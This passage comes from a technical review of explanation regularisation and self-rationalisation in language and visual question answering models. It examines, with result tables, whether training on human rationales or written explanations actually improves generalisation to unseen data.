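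Ferreira and colleagues found that neither their sentiment models' scores on the SST development set nor the plausibility of the models' explanations there predicted which models did well on unseen data. They also measured plausibility on the unseen data itself, using Movies and 50 annotated Yelp reviews, and found no correlation with classification performance. Choosing a model this way would have been laborious even if it had worked, because someone has to mark rationales in the new texts first.

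A development set may be more useful for rejecting a poor training method than for choosing between runs. Across ER-Test's eighteen variants, average accuracy on the SST development set has a rank correlation of about 0.65 with accuracy on Movies. Much of this correlation comes from the six variants with a learned extractor, which tend to do badly on both datasets. Among the other twelve, it is only about 0.3.

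As with the "superb" and "acting" models, researchers can't use familiar data to choose between runs that fit it equally well. A small labelled sample from the new source would help much more. With 100 labelled reviews, they could nearly always tell a model that gets 93% right from one that gets 83% right. They could also train on the sample.

Such a sample would also help test whether ER is useful in practice. If ER helps mainly by preventing bad runs, then training several baselines and using the sample to discard the bad ones might work just as well. Collecting one hundred labels takes much less time than collecting rationales for thousands of training examples, though training several models takes more computation.

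## Whether the gains come from relying on the rationales

An ER model can do better on unseen data without relying more on the words people marked. Adding any second loss changes training. It may, for instance, keep the model from fitting the training labels too closely, which could help on unfamiliar text whichever words the annotators had marked. Researchers have tested whether the gains come from the rationales by measuring which words ER models rely on, and by training models on random marks to see whether the gain disappears.

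### Measuring reliance with other attribution methods

ER trains the machine rationale to match the human one, so a good match afterwards doesn't show that the model's reasons have changed. Ferreira and colleagues therefore checked their sentiment models with attribution methods that had played no part in training. They trained BigBird on SST, guiding either its top-layer attention, its attention rollout or its input times gradient scores towards the human rationales. Then they computed machine rationales for every model with all three methods and with two more expensive ones:

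- ALTI estimates how much each position contributes to the others in every layer's attention step, then combines the estimates across layers.
- DecompX splits each vector into the parts that came from each input word and follows these parts through the whole network, including components that ALTI leaves out.

These are still estimates, but Ferreira and colleagues had some reason to trust them. They tested each method on baseline models by removing the words it ranked highest, or keeping only those words, and measuring how the model's confidence changed. ALTI and DecompX identified the influential words best.

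Their main plausibility score, AUC, pairs every marked word in a text with every unmarked word and gives the percentage of pairs in which the marked word has the higher attribution score. Suppose "superb" is the only marked word in "the acting is superb", and the machine rationale is (0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.5). "Superb" scores higher than "the" and "is" but lower than "acting", so the AUC is 67. A random ranking would average 50.

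The table gives average scores on SST's development set. The last three rows are for a stricter kind of training, explained below.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input times gradient | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| ER, attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 |
| ER, rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| ER, input times gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
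| Constrained, attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 |
| Constrained, rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 |
| Constrained, input times gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 |

Guiding top-layer attention raises its plausibility from 35.6 to 78.6 but hardly changes DecompX's. Likewise, on 50 annotated Yelp reviews, attention's plausibility rises from 51.9 to 69.7, while DecompX's falls slightly, from 60.3 to 59.3. Ferreira and colleagues also compared how the baseline and the attention-guided models ranked the words of each text. The two models' rankings differed about as much as those of two baselines with different seeds, except when the words were ranked by top-layer attention.

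ALTI is a partial exception. Its rise from 59.0 to 64.5 is nearly six standard errors, so it isn't due to chance, although Ferreira and colleagues call it small. But ALTI's calculation includes the top layer's attention, so it could rise even if only that layer changed. On the Yelp reviews, it rises by only about one point.

Applying the explanation loss to rollout or input-times-gradient scores barely changed even those scores' agreement with human rationales. Yet in ER-Test, input times gradient gave some of the largest gains. If the loss had as little effect on the scores there, those models can't have improved by relying much more on the marked words. But ER-Test scaled the attribution scores differently, so its loss may have had more effect.

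The plausibility score is also crude. The baseline classifies 94% of SST correctly, yet its DecompX score is not far above chance. SST's rationale marks every word in "the greatest family-oriented", so a model that sensibly relied only on "greatest" would lose points.

The DecompX score could also barely change if ER removed a shortcut. Suppose a text has 12 marked and 13 unmarked words, which makes 156 pairs. If ER moves one unmarked word from the top of the ranking to the bottom, 12 pairs change order and that text's score rises by 7.7 points. If this happens in one text out of ten, the average rises by less than a point, which variation between runs could easily hide. The unchanged DecompX score therefore rules out a general shift towards the marked words, but ER may still have removed a shortcut that the model used in only a few texts.

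### Matching the rationale in one layer

Attention can match the rationale while the model's reasons for its label stay the same. In the earlier example, "the acting is superb", the explanation loss is lowest when all the top-layer attention from the marker at the start of the input, which the classifier uses to choose the label, is on "superb".

But the vector at the position of "superb" can also contain information about other words. Suppose that in the layer below, 80% of its content came from "acting" and 20% from "superb". If the top layer then puts a weight of 1 on "superb" and 0 on "acting", its weights match the human rationale perfectly, but most of the information that reaches the classifier still comes from "acting".

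Attention rollout would catch this, because it multiplies the weights along each path through the network. It would give "acting" 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 and "superb" 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. The full formula also allows for the part of each vector that a layer passes on unchanged:

*R*ₗ = (½*A*ₗ + ½*I*) *R*ₗ₋₁

Here *A*ₗ is the table of attention weights in layer *l*, *I* is the identity matrix, which represents each position keeping its own content, and *R*ₗ is the rollout up to that layer. Since *R*ₗ includes the weights of all the layers below, a loss on rollout directly affects every layer. A loss on top-layer attention affects the lower layers only through their role in producing the desired top-layer weights, so it does not penalise mixing "acting" into the position of "superb".

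The evidence fits this account. Ferreira and colleagues computed plausibility layer by layer and found that attention guidance had changed it only in the top layer. They call this "hacking" the explanation loss. Changing one layer is an easy way for training to reduce that loss. In the NLI study by Stacey and colleagues, attention also shifted one layer further down, so the effect may not always stop at the supervised layer.

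The same pattern may exist in hate speech detection. Eilertsen and colleagues supervised a single attention head in BERT's eighth layer. A score for the overlap between the most-attended words and the human highlights rose from 0.130 in ordinary BERT to 0.539. They also measured how far the model's confidence fell when they deleted the most-attended words. The fall was 0.417, compared with 0.447 for ordinary BERT, although it should have grown if supervision had made the model depend more on the highlighted words. When they kept only the most-attended words, the supervised model lost no confidence on average, which was an improvement over ordinary BERT. The highlighted words are therefore enough for its prediction, but it can apparently make much the same prediction from the other words.

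Kamp and colleagues provide more indirect evidence. For each text, they measured how far the probability of the correct label fell when they kept only the marked words. If attention supervision works by making models rely on those words, it should help most where they are enough to predict the label. On the tasks where supervision had worked best, three of the four models instead improved mainly on texts where the other words also mattered.

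### Forcing the model to rely on marked words

Ordinary ER adds the two losses together, so a model can keep a high explanation loss if reducing it would make classification worse. Ferreira and colleagues removed this option with constrained training:

minimise the task loss, subject to explanation loss ≤ *b*

To choose the bound *b*, they first trained models on the explanation loss alone to see how low it could go. They then trained classifiers, adjusting the weight on the explanation loss during training and raising it while the loss was above the bound. They kept a model only if its explanation loss on the development set was within 10% of the bound for that set.

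Constraining top-layer attention still left DecompX plausibility at 56.8, so a model can match the human rationales almost perfectly in that layer without changing what it bases its predictions on. Constraining rollout did change this, raising DecompX plausibility from 57.5 to 81.3, and plausibility also rose under every other method in the table. The next table shows classification performance as macro F1 averaged over fifteen seeds.

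| Training | SST | Movies | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon films and TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 94.36 | 91.01 | 94.41 | 91.20 | 83.89 |
| Constrained, attention | 94.45 | 90.59 | 94.52 | 90.65 | 83.38 |
| Constrained, rollout | 91.11 | 89.56 | 92.40 | 89.19 | 81.44 |
| Constrained, input times gradient | 91.59 | 75.80 | 88.99 | 83.35 | 79.95 |

With rollout, the score falls on every dataset. The two-point drop on Yelp is about six standard errors, so variation between seeds can't explain it. Input times gradient does worse still, but its results are hard to interpret because only about one training run in three reduced both losses, and the scores on Movies have a standard deviation of 15 points.

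In this experiment, the models that rely most on the marked words do worst on unseen data, when they should do best if that reliance made models generalise. The small gains of ordinary ER appear only in models whose reliance on the marked words has hardly changed. These results are the best evidence that the usual explanation for those gains is wrong, at least for sentiment models trained on SST.

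The drops with rollout don't show that relying on the right words is harmful, because the rollout target gives all marked words in a text equal weight. It trains a model to treat "the" and "greatest" as equally important when both are marked. A model that meets this constraint has less room to concentrate on the words that decide the label, or to use an unmarked word that changes their meaning. That would lower the score on familiar text too, and the largest drop with rollout is on SST itself.

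The constraint is also extreme. With rollout, the explanation loss was 0.064 after ordinary ER, 0.033 after constrained training, and 0.032 when the model trained only on the explanation loss. There are no classification scores on unseen data for models with explanation losses between the first two values. Ferreira and colleagues tried values of λ up to 100 and found that the task loss on SST's development set rose as the explanation loss fell. But a model that gives up an informative shortcut would be expected to have a higher loss on familiar data, so this result can't settle whether moderate reliance on the rationales would help on unseen data.

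There is a little evidence that the gains might come from relying on the rationales. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* varied the relative weight of labels and rationales when training on HateXplain. Performance on the unseen HatEval tweets mostly rose along with plausibility, except when the labels had very little weight. The study measured plausibility with LIME, which probes a trained model using only its inputs and outputs, so a change confined to one attention layer is unlikely to explain the rise in plausibility. But the gain on HatEval was tiny.

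The forced reliance may carry over only partly to new text. On the Yelp reviews, constrained rollout raised DecompX plausibility only from 60.3 to 67.9, a much smaller rise than on SST. Part of the difference may come from how the Yelp rationales were produced. A language model drafted them from five hand-marked examples and the researchers corrected them, so they may not follow the same style as SST's. A model that has learned SST's style would not match the Yelp rationales perfectly even if it relied on sensible words.

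Finally, all of this evidence comes from one task and one pre-trained model. Ferreira and colleagues think other tasks are unlikely to behave differently, but the effect of ER on accuracy varies so much between tasks that this needs testing.

### Random cues for questions about images

The best-known test with random marks comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image. Models often learn to answer from the question alone. If most bananas in the training images are yellow, a model can answer "What colour is the banana?" without using the image. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this because the usual answers to each type of question differ between its training and test sets.

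Two methods, HINT and SCR, seemed to solve this problem with the image equivalent of ER. They train a model so that its answer is more sensitive to the image regions that people consider relevant. HINT uses records of where people looked, and SCR uses regions that match people's written explanations. Both raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 by eight to ten points, and their developers attributed the gains to the model's better use of the image.

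In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with irrelevant cues and with random cues. For irrelevant cues, they subtracted each region's human importance score from 1, so the least relevant regions got the highest scores. For random cues, they drew the scores at random. The table gives accuracy for HINT, averaged over five runs. VQAv2 is a related dataset in which the usual answers are the same in training and testing.

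| Training | VQA-CPv2, training data | VQA-CPv2, test | VQAv2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Human cues | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant cues | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| Random cues | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| No cues, extra penalty | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

Human cues raise the test score by 8.1 points, and random cues raise it by 8.0, to 48.1. Drawing new random cue scores in every pass through the data also gives 48.1. SCR likewise scores 49.1 or 49.2 with every kind of cue.

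Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the methods work by making the model fit its training data less closely, so that it relies less on the answers that were common in training. This helps when the common answers change at test time and hurts when they don't. Accuracy fell on both the training data and VQAv2, which should not have happened if the model had learned to look in the right place.

The last row reports a test of this idea without any cues. For a random 1% of the training questions, an additional loss pulls the score of every answer towards zero, including the correct one. If *p* is the model's score for the correct answer, the ordinary loss is −log *p* and the additional loss is −log(1 − *p*). Their sum is smallest at *p* = 0.5, so the model learns to be unsure of answers it would otherwise give confidently. The model trained with this crude penalty reached 48.9%, slightly more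 than HINT with human cues.

Human cues did have some effect on which regions influenced the models' answers. With HINT, the region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant ones about 30% of the time, more often than with irrelevant or random cues. The models trained on human and random cues were also both right or both wrong on only 91% of questions, compared with 97% for two models trained on different kinds of random cues. The human cues therefore changed some answers without changing the number of correct ones.

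The parallel with text is limited because VQA-CPv2 deliberately reverses the usual answers, so almost anything that makes a model rely on them less will help. Moving from film reviews to Yelp involves no such reversal, and a less confident sentiment model has no obvious advantage there. The results do suggest another explanation for the lower variation between runs that Ferreira and colleagues found with ER. A second loss might steady training regardless of which words are marked.

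### Replies to the random-cue result

In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) developed a method that does depend on its annotations. It combines objectives that train the model to answer correctly when given only the relevant regions, to give uncertain predictions when given only irrelevant ones, to have low sensitivity to irrelevant regions, and to have importance scores that match the annotations. They tested it on three datasets where the usual answers again differed between training and testing.

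| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 36.80 | 31.80 | 28.76 |
| Random regions hidden, no annotations | 39.08 | 31.65 | 29.34 |
| VisFIS | 43.78 | 34.88 | 31.21 |
| VisFIS, random annotations | 33.28 | 29.93 | 27.51 |

Random annotations take accuracy below the baseline on all three datasets, so the gains from VisFIS can't be a general side effect of the extra losses. But random annotations are not a neutral comparison for this method, because they train the model to be unsure whenever it sees only "irrelevant" regions, which now often contain the answer. The second row is a fairer comparison, since the model there is trained on partly hidden images without any annotations. Against that row, VisFIS gains 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI instead of 10.5. The gain is also largest on CLEVR-XAI, where the program that generated the images supplies exact annotations, and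 smallest on VQA-HAT, where people uncovered parts of a blurred image with a mouse.

The older methods did no better than before. In the same experiments, HINT's approach scored 37.96 on CLEVR-XAI, lower than the score from training on partly hidden images without annotations.

Even VisFIS's gains don't come from making explanations look more human. On CLEVR-XAI, the plausibility of its explanations, measured as a rank correlation with the annotations, was 22.67, below the baseline's 28.82. Ying and colleagues found that, across individual answers, plausibility was associated with correctness only where the explanation was also faithful to the model. Among the most faithful explanations, the answer was correct about 90% of the time when the explanation was most plausible and about 12.5% when it was least plausible. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility made almost no difference. As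 Ferreira and colleagues describe it, guided top-layer attention became plausible without becoming faithful.

Another objection is that flawed training data prevented a fair test of the methods. The models in these studies receive a list of objects that a detector found in the image, not the image itself, and the detector often misses or misidentifies things. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that only 30% of their GQA training questions came with all the visual information needed to answer them. Researchers had also chosen the relevant objects by location alone, so more than half of the objects marked as relevant were not. If a question is about a cow and the detector has reported a different object where the cow is, training the model to rely on that object teaches it nothing useful.

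Reich and Schultz corrected the training data by adding the missing information and marking only objects with the right content. They also tested separately on questions for which the detector had found everything. The table shows how much each method changed accuracy, compared with a baseline trained on the same inputs. AttAlign simply trains the model's attention to match the annotations.

| Method | Usual training, all test questions | Corrected training, complete test questions |
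|---|---|---|
| AttAlign | −0.88 | +3.63 |
| HINT | −1.41 | +1.63 |
| SCR | −0.29 | +1.80 |
| VisFIS | +0.88 | +6.30 |

All four methods now help, and attention supervision, which earlier work had dismissed, helps more than HINT or SCR. The random-cue result still counts against HINT and SCR. When Reich and Schultz kept the corrected inputs but chose the relevant objects by location, which introduces errors, HINT lost only 0.7 points and SCR 0.4, so most of their small gains evidently don't depend on accurate cues. AttAlign and VisFIS each lost more than two points, which is better evidence that they use the annotations. On VQA-HAT, where the annotations are less exact, the corrections brought no consistent benefit.

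Wrong marks are a problem for ER, but missing information is not a problem in the same way, because a text classifier receives every word of its input. The image results suggest that guidance works better when the marks are precise, and SST's marks are imprecise, covering almost half of every text.

The tests may also be at fault. Reich and Schultz found in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024) that a standard model answered 50% of the questions in VQA-CPv2 correctly, counting partly accepted answers, but only 14% both correctly and with proper reliance on the relevant objects. If models can get most of their correct answers without properly relying on those objects, their scores are weak evidence of whether a method has taught them to do so. The test could miss a real improvement or suggest one that didn't happen.

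A stricter test changed the relevant object in the model's input, for example from a cat to a dog, but kept the same question, such as "What animal is it?" The standard model's accuracy fell from 40% on the original inputs to 16% on the altered ones, and it rarely answered correctly on an altered input without relying on the relevant object. Training with the missing information filled in raised accuracy on the altered inputs to 64%.

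The altered questions are much like a contrast set for text. On one such set, the edited film reviews, ER's extra gain was too small to show that models rely more on the marked words.

### Random rationales for text

Random-rationale controls are rare for text, and there seems to be none for the sentiment models behind most of the reported gains on unseen data. It would not be difficult to shuffle the marks within each SST sentence, tune λ again, train fifteen models and test them on Yelp and Movies. If they matched models trained on the real marks, the gains would not depend on which words people had marked.

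Stacey and colleagues ran the clearest control so far, for NLI, in which shuffling the attention targets took accuracy below the baseline. But misleading targets may themselves do harm, as they do with VisFIS, so the gain over the baseline is a better measure of the value of good rationales. On MNLI, that gain was less than one point.

*Disagreeing Rationales* compares human rationales with randomly sampled words for hate speech detection, using the attention supervision of Eilertsen and colleagues. On HateXplain, accuracy was 69.6% with the words that most annotators had marked and 65.9% with random words. On a Portuguese dataset, it was 90.4% with both. Each figure comes from a single seed and from test data similar to the training data, so these results provide little evidence about generalisation.

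The sampled words may not have been very random either. On HateXplain, the attention of the model trained on them overlapped with the human highlights slightly more than the attention of the model trained on the highlights themselves (0.557 against 0.539), and far more than ordinary BERT's. Marks unrelated to the human ones would be very unlikely to produce this. The sampling probably favoured words that at least one annotator had marked, in which case the comparison is between two sets of human marks.

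Two further controls use written explanations instead of marked words. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) trained NLI models to write an explanation along with the label, and shuffled the explanations among the training examples to test whether any extra output would help as much. Models trained on shuffled explanations were less robust than those trained on the originals, except on the HANS sentence pairs. The pattern was similar for four language models, so it is less likely to be due to chance in a single run. The content of the explanations seems to matter here, though the exception weakens this evidence because HANS is the test designed to catch a specific shortcut.

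*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) tried the experiment on models that learn from a few examples in the prompt. Swapping explanations between examples in the same dataset had mixed effects, and on some datasets it made little difference. Using explanations from a different dataset consistently lowered performance. An explanation can help merely by showing what a suitable answer looks like, so a model may benefit from explanations without using the reasons they give.

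## Models trained to write out their explanations

Most current language models generate text, so researchers can train them on explanations by adding the explanation to the text the model learns to produce. For the review "the acting is superb", a baseline model learns to output "positive", while a model trained on explanations learns to follow that label with a sentence such as "The reviewer calls the acting superb". Researchers call this self-rationalisation.

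ER penalises a mismatch between the human rationale and an estimate of what drove the answer. Self-rationalisation has no such penalty. If the label comes first, the loss is

loss = −log P(label | input) − log P(explanation | input, label)

The first term is the baseline's loss, and the second rewards the model for imitating the explanation given the label. A model that treats "acting" as a sign of praise can label the sentence correctly and still write that the reviewer calls the acting superb. Both terms are then low, even though the model based the label on the wrong word. The explanation can influence the label only through the weights the two outputs share.

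If the model writes its explanation first, as in step-by-step reasoning, it can use that explanation when choosing the label. The explanation can then change the label, but the model may still base its choice on something else. *TraceForge* (2026), a study of training on reconstructed reasoning, points out that written reasoning need not reveal the computation behind an answer.

In ER, the researcher sets the weight of the explanation loss. When a model is trained to write out its explanations, that weight depends partly on how long they are, because every token adds a term to the loss. If a label is one token and its explanation is 29, the label supplies one of the 30 terms.

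### Adapting the tests

A test on an unseen dataset needs only the label, but evaluators must extract it from the model's output. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* takes the first token of one model's output as the label and looks for a named field in the other's. If the field is missing, the example has no label and the model gets no credit. A low score can therefore mean that the model got the format wrong, which is how the paper explains some poor results after training on very few examples.

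It helps to report formatting separately from accuracy. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), which studies how models lose their written reasoning during further training, reports ordinary accuracy and accuracy on only the responses that contain valid reasoning. The second figure can mislead on its own. A model that produces valid reasoning for only the easiest 400 of 1,000 questions and answers 360 of them correctly scores 90% on this measure, however badly it does on the other 600.

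Another option is to have a second model judge the answers. *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (Cao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that also wrote some of the training examples. It might be more likely to accept answers in its own style, so a sample of its verdicts needs checking by hand.

Researchers can still measure contrast consistency on the labels, and they can also check whether the explanation changes with the text. For example, when an edit changes "superb" to "dreadful", a model might correctly change its label to "negative" but still write that the reviewer praises the acting. If the explanation does change, this shows only that the model can describe the new text. A stricter test is to use the explanation to predict which other edits would change the answer, then make those edits and see whether the answer changes.

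In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that edits prompts to find the causes of unexpected behaviour in language models. They asked other AI agents to predict the results of the edits. Agents with tools for reading a model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Researchers could use similar experiments to test the explanations a model writes for its own labels.

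Functional tests with a fixed answer are easy to apply to models that write out their explanations, but tests that compare confidence before and after an edit are harder. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures confidence by generating ten responses and counting how many give the most common answer. If a model answers "positive" 70% of the time and an edit has no effect on it, the share of "positive" answers would still fall by more than 0.1, CheckList's margin, in nearly a quarter of comparisons between two sets of ten responses. Such tests need many more samples or direct access to the label's probability.

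### More data, less benefit

In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović tested whether self-rationalisation reduces reliance on shortcuts. They trained small and large versions of T5, BART and GPT-2, with 140 to 774 million parameters, on two tasks. For NLI they used 1,000 to 100,000 training examples from e-SNLI, and for multiple-choice commonsense questions they used 1,000 to 7,598. The models produced the label before the explanation, and the results were averaged over five seeds for NLI and ten for the commonsense questions.

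For NLI, they used the HANS pairs, SNLI-hard, and examples that people had edited to change the label. They also selected SNLI test examples in which a telltale word appears with an unexpected label, such as "nobody" in a pair that is not a contradiction. They excluded any example in which another word pointed to the correct label, which left only 333.

The table gives accuracy for the larger BART with 1,000 training examples. In the last column, each training example has another example's explanation.

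| Test | Labels only | With explanations | Shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 84.62 | 85.67 | 84.03 |
| Edited examples | 71.20 | 72.95 | 69.09 |
| SNLI-hard | 73.68 | 75.24 | 71.87 |
| Telltale word, unexpected label | 73.82 | 75.86 | 71.31 |
| HANS | 50.18 | 50.62 | 51.04 |

Explanations improve the score on every test, but about half or more of each gain may be a general improvement, since the SNLI score also rises by a point. The harder tests gain only 0.5 to 1 point more than SNLI, which is not much larger than the standard errors. Shuffled explanations do better on HANS, but this looks unimportant because a model that always answers "entailment" would also get 50%.

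With more data, the benefit mostly disappeared or reversed. Models that also learned to explain generally did worse on SNLI-hard and on the examples with telltale words, except for the larger BART. The larger T5 was a partial exception, as the gap between its accuracy on easy and hard examples narrowed. Both T5 models did worse on HANS at every training size. By contrast, the attention supervision of Stacey and colleagues slightly raised accuracy on SNLI-hard even with all of e-SNLI. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but the same annotations may help more when they supervise the classifier's attention than when the model has to write them.

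Ross, Peters and Marasović found that the larger version of each model usually benefited more or suffered less from learning to write explanations. Perhaps this task takes up capacity that a small model needs for the labels. In their early trials, models had done better when the training data also included a copy of each example without its explanation.

The kind of explanation mattered too. With 1,000 commonsense questions for training, explanations of why the correct answer is right, such as why you would get a dog from a pet store, raised the larger BART's accuracy from 48.3% to 50.5%. Explanations of why the other options are wrong lowered it to 44.2%, and cutting these explanations to the length of the first kind did not help. Accuracy on the hard questions moved in the same directions. But the gap in accuracy between easy and hard questions never changed by more than its standard error,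 so these results are little evidence about shortcuts.

A year later, *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (Ludan, Meng and colleagues, 2023) reported much better results with GPT-3, a far larger model. The researchers planted cues that predicted the label in the training data and removed them from the test data. Training GPT-3 to write explanations reduced the resulting loss of accuracy by 15.4 points on e-SNLI, and by between 1.2 and 9.1 points on three other tasks. Larger models gained more, and the method also worked with explanations the model had written itself.

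Model size may account for some of the difference between the two studies, but planted cues are also an easier case because explanations don't need to mention them. SNLI's natural shortcuts include words like "nobody", which often belong in a correct explanation of a contradiction, so learning to write that explanation is unlikely to make the model rely less on the word.

### Nineteen unseen datasets

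*Self-Rationalization in the Wild* covers far more unseen datasets than any of the ER studies. It trains T5-Large and OLMo-7B on either e-SNLI or e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with explanations by GPT-3. Of the 19 test datasets, nine are for NLI, six for fact-checking and four for spotting false statements in machine-written summaries. The average premise length ranges from 9 to 644 words across these datasets.

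The table shows four of the 704 trained models. The middle columns give average macro F1, and the last column gives an automatic score for the explanations, from 0 to 100.

| Model and training data | NLI | Fact-checking | Summaries | All 19 | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, all of e-SNLI | 58.4 | 55.6 | 52.8 | 56.3 | 34.3 |
| T5, all of e-FEVER | 55.7 | 58.4 | 57.1 | 56.9 | 19.1 |
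| OLMo, e-SNLI, 128 examples per label | 55.0 | 55.2 | 58.3 | 55.7 | 30.3 |
| OLMo, e-FEVER, 128 examples per label | 61.0 | 64.2 | 66.8 | 63.2 | 30.7 |

These scores are modest, since random guessing would get around 40. The choice of training dataset mattered more than how the researchers selected examples from it, and scores on each dataset's own test data would have been a poor guide to that choice. OLMo scored 82.8 on e-SNLI's test data after training on e-SNLI, and 58.9 on e-FEVER's after training on e-FEVER. On unseen data, it did better after training on e-FEVER, scoring 59.9 compared with 54.3 after training on e-SNLI. Because e-FEVER is harder, a low score on its own test data does not mean that a model has learned less from it.

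The study can't show whether explanations improved the labels, because every model in the main comparison learned to write explanations and none was trained on labels alone. The models differ in whether they had a small or full training set and in whether the training examples were selected carefully or at random. T5 also had an advantage because its general training included MNLI and other NLI datasets.

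In a human evaluation, 468 crowd workers judged whether explanations justified the correct label. The 1,560 explanations came from 13 models on three datasets, all for examples that the model had labelled correctly. A T5 model trained on 64 examples per label scored 0.679 out of 1, and one trained on all of e-SNLI scored 0.678, so a few hundred explanations seem to be enough to teach the format. OLMo's score dropped sharply, to 0.408, when it was trained on all of e-SNLI, perhaps because so much training on short photo captions weakened its more general skills.

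For all 19 datasets, the researchers used the automatic score, which comes from a model that predicts whether people would accept an explanation. Its rank correlation with the crowd workers' judgements was 0.48, which was moderate but the best of four automatic measures. The paper also reports that models that predict labels more accurately tend to write better explanations. This is partly a result of the scoring method, which rates every explanation as a justification of the correct label, so a good defence of a wrong label scores badly.

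An explanation can also convince people without reflecting how the model reached its answer. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models to give more faithful explanations and tested them on other classification tasks. The training carried over when the explanation consisted of the important words, the style closest to a human rationale. A model trained on tweets labelled for sentiment gained 0.072 in faithfulness on SNLI and 0.044 on news topics. The training did not carry over reliably when the model had to say which words to hide or how to edit the text to change its answer, two styles that are closer to what a contrast set tests.

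### When explanations lower accuracy

Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to write an explanation before its answer. They trained it separately on 18 datasets, with up to 20,000 examples each, using GPT-3.5 explanations that had led to the correct answer. Accuracy was lower on 11 datasets than after training on answers alone. It was more than 40 points higher on all four mathematics datasets, and also higher on two sets of science exam questions.

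Accuracy dropped by only 0.2 points on customer reviews. On pairs of questions that may mean the same thing, it dropped by 9.2 points with the standard settings and by 4.7 after a search for better settings. Explanations seem to help when a task needs several steps, and to have little effect or do some harm when the model can recognise the answer directly, as it usually can in sentiment analysis.

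Zhu and colleagues fitted a line that predicts the change in accuracy from the accuracy of the model trained on answers alone. The paper prints it with a plus sign, which would mean a gain of at least 67 points on every task. The trend it describes requires a minus:

change in accuracy = 0.673 − 0.803 × accuracy without explanations

By this formula, explanations help when accuracy without them is below about 84%. Part of the pattern is unavoidable, because a model that is right 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points.

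To find the cause of the harm, they replaced the explanations in three datasets with meaningless markers of the same length. Accuracy returned to the level of training on answers alone, so the harm came from the content of the explanations. They then examined 100 cases that only the model trained to write explanations got wrong. The reasoning made no sense in 57, missed the point in 18 and merely repeated the question in 23. For example, when asked to classify the question "What position did Willie Davis play in baseball?" by topic, the model wrote that the question was about a position and chose "entity", but the dataset's label was "human being".

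Explanations did more to improve reliability, which Zhu and colleagues measured as calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The researchers grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. This calibration error fell on 12 of the 18 datasets. On the five with the largest improvements, it averaged 0.506 after training on answers alone and 0.059 after training with explanations.

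The changes in accuracy and calibration had a correlation of 0.97. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks, but part of it may come from how calibration was measured. If a model gives the same answer in all ten responses to a question, its confidence is 1. If it does this for every question, its calibration error equals its error rate, so raising its accuracy necessarily improves its calibration.

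These results all come from data similar to the models' training data. Zhu and colleagues describe training on a mixture of tasks as an out-of-distribution check, but the full mixture includes data from the tasks they test. The results therefore don't show whether explanations keep a model calibrated on an unseen dataset.

### Explanations or extra words?

In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) compared training on labels alone with training on labels plus explanations. They trained Mistral-7B to rate how natural a conversation sounds, using one of six collections at a time, and tested each model on the other five. The collections ranged from chatbot logs to film dialogue. Explanations reduced the error in 27 of the 30 comparisons, although the paper mentions only one exception. Mean squared error fell by 23% on average on unseen collections, from 0.0243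 to 0.0187, and by 15% on the collections the models were trained on.

That is a larger and more consistent benefit than Ross, Peters and Marasović found. The test conversations were new, but the same three language models supplied the ratings and explanations for all six collections, so the explanations may have helped the trained model learn those raters' particular standards. People rated only a small additional test set.

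Shah and colleagues also replaced the explanations with random words. For this comparison, they trained on a mixture of all six collections, so most of the test data was familiar. The table gives the average error over seven test sets.

| Text added to the rating | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 |
| Random words from other explanations | 0.0154 |
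| Random words from explanations of the same rating | 0.0150 |
| The real explanation | 0.0124 |

Random words from other explanations give nearly half the full benefit, although they form no sentences and are unrelated to the conversation. Shah and colleagues think the extra words keep the model from fitting the ratings too closely. Models trained on ratings alone often began doing worse on test data after one pass through the training data, while those trained with explanations stayed stable. The image models trained on random cues showed a similar effect. But here the real explanations are still clearly better than any random text, so their content matters as well.

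### Learning shortcuts from a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace is the sequence of steps a model writes before its answer. It gives the model more to learn from than an answer alone, but also more chances to learn shortcuts. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, using small Transformers that evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1) and keep only the last digit at each step. The steps in this example give 4, then 6, then 7.

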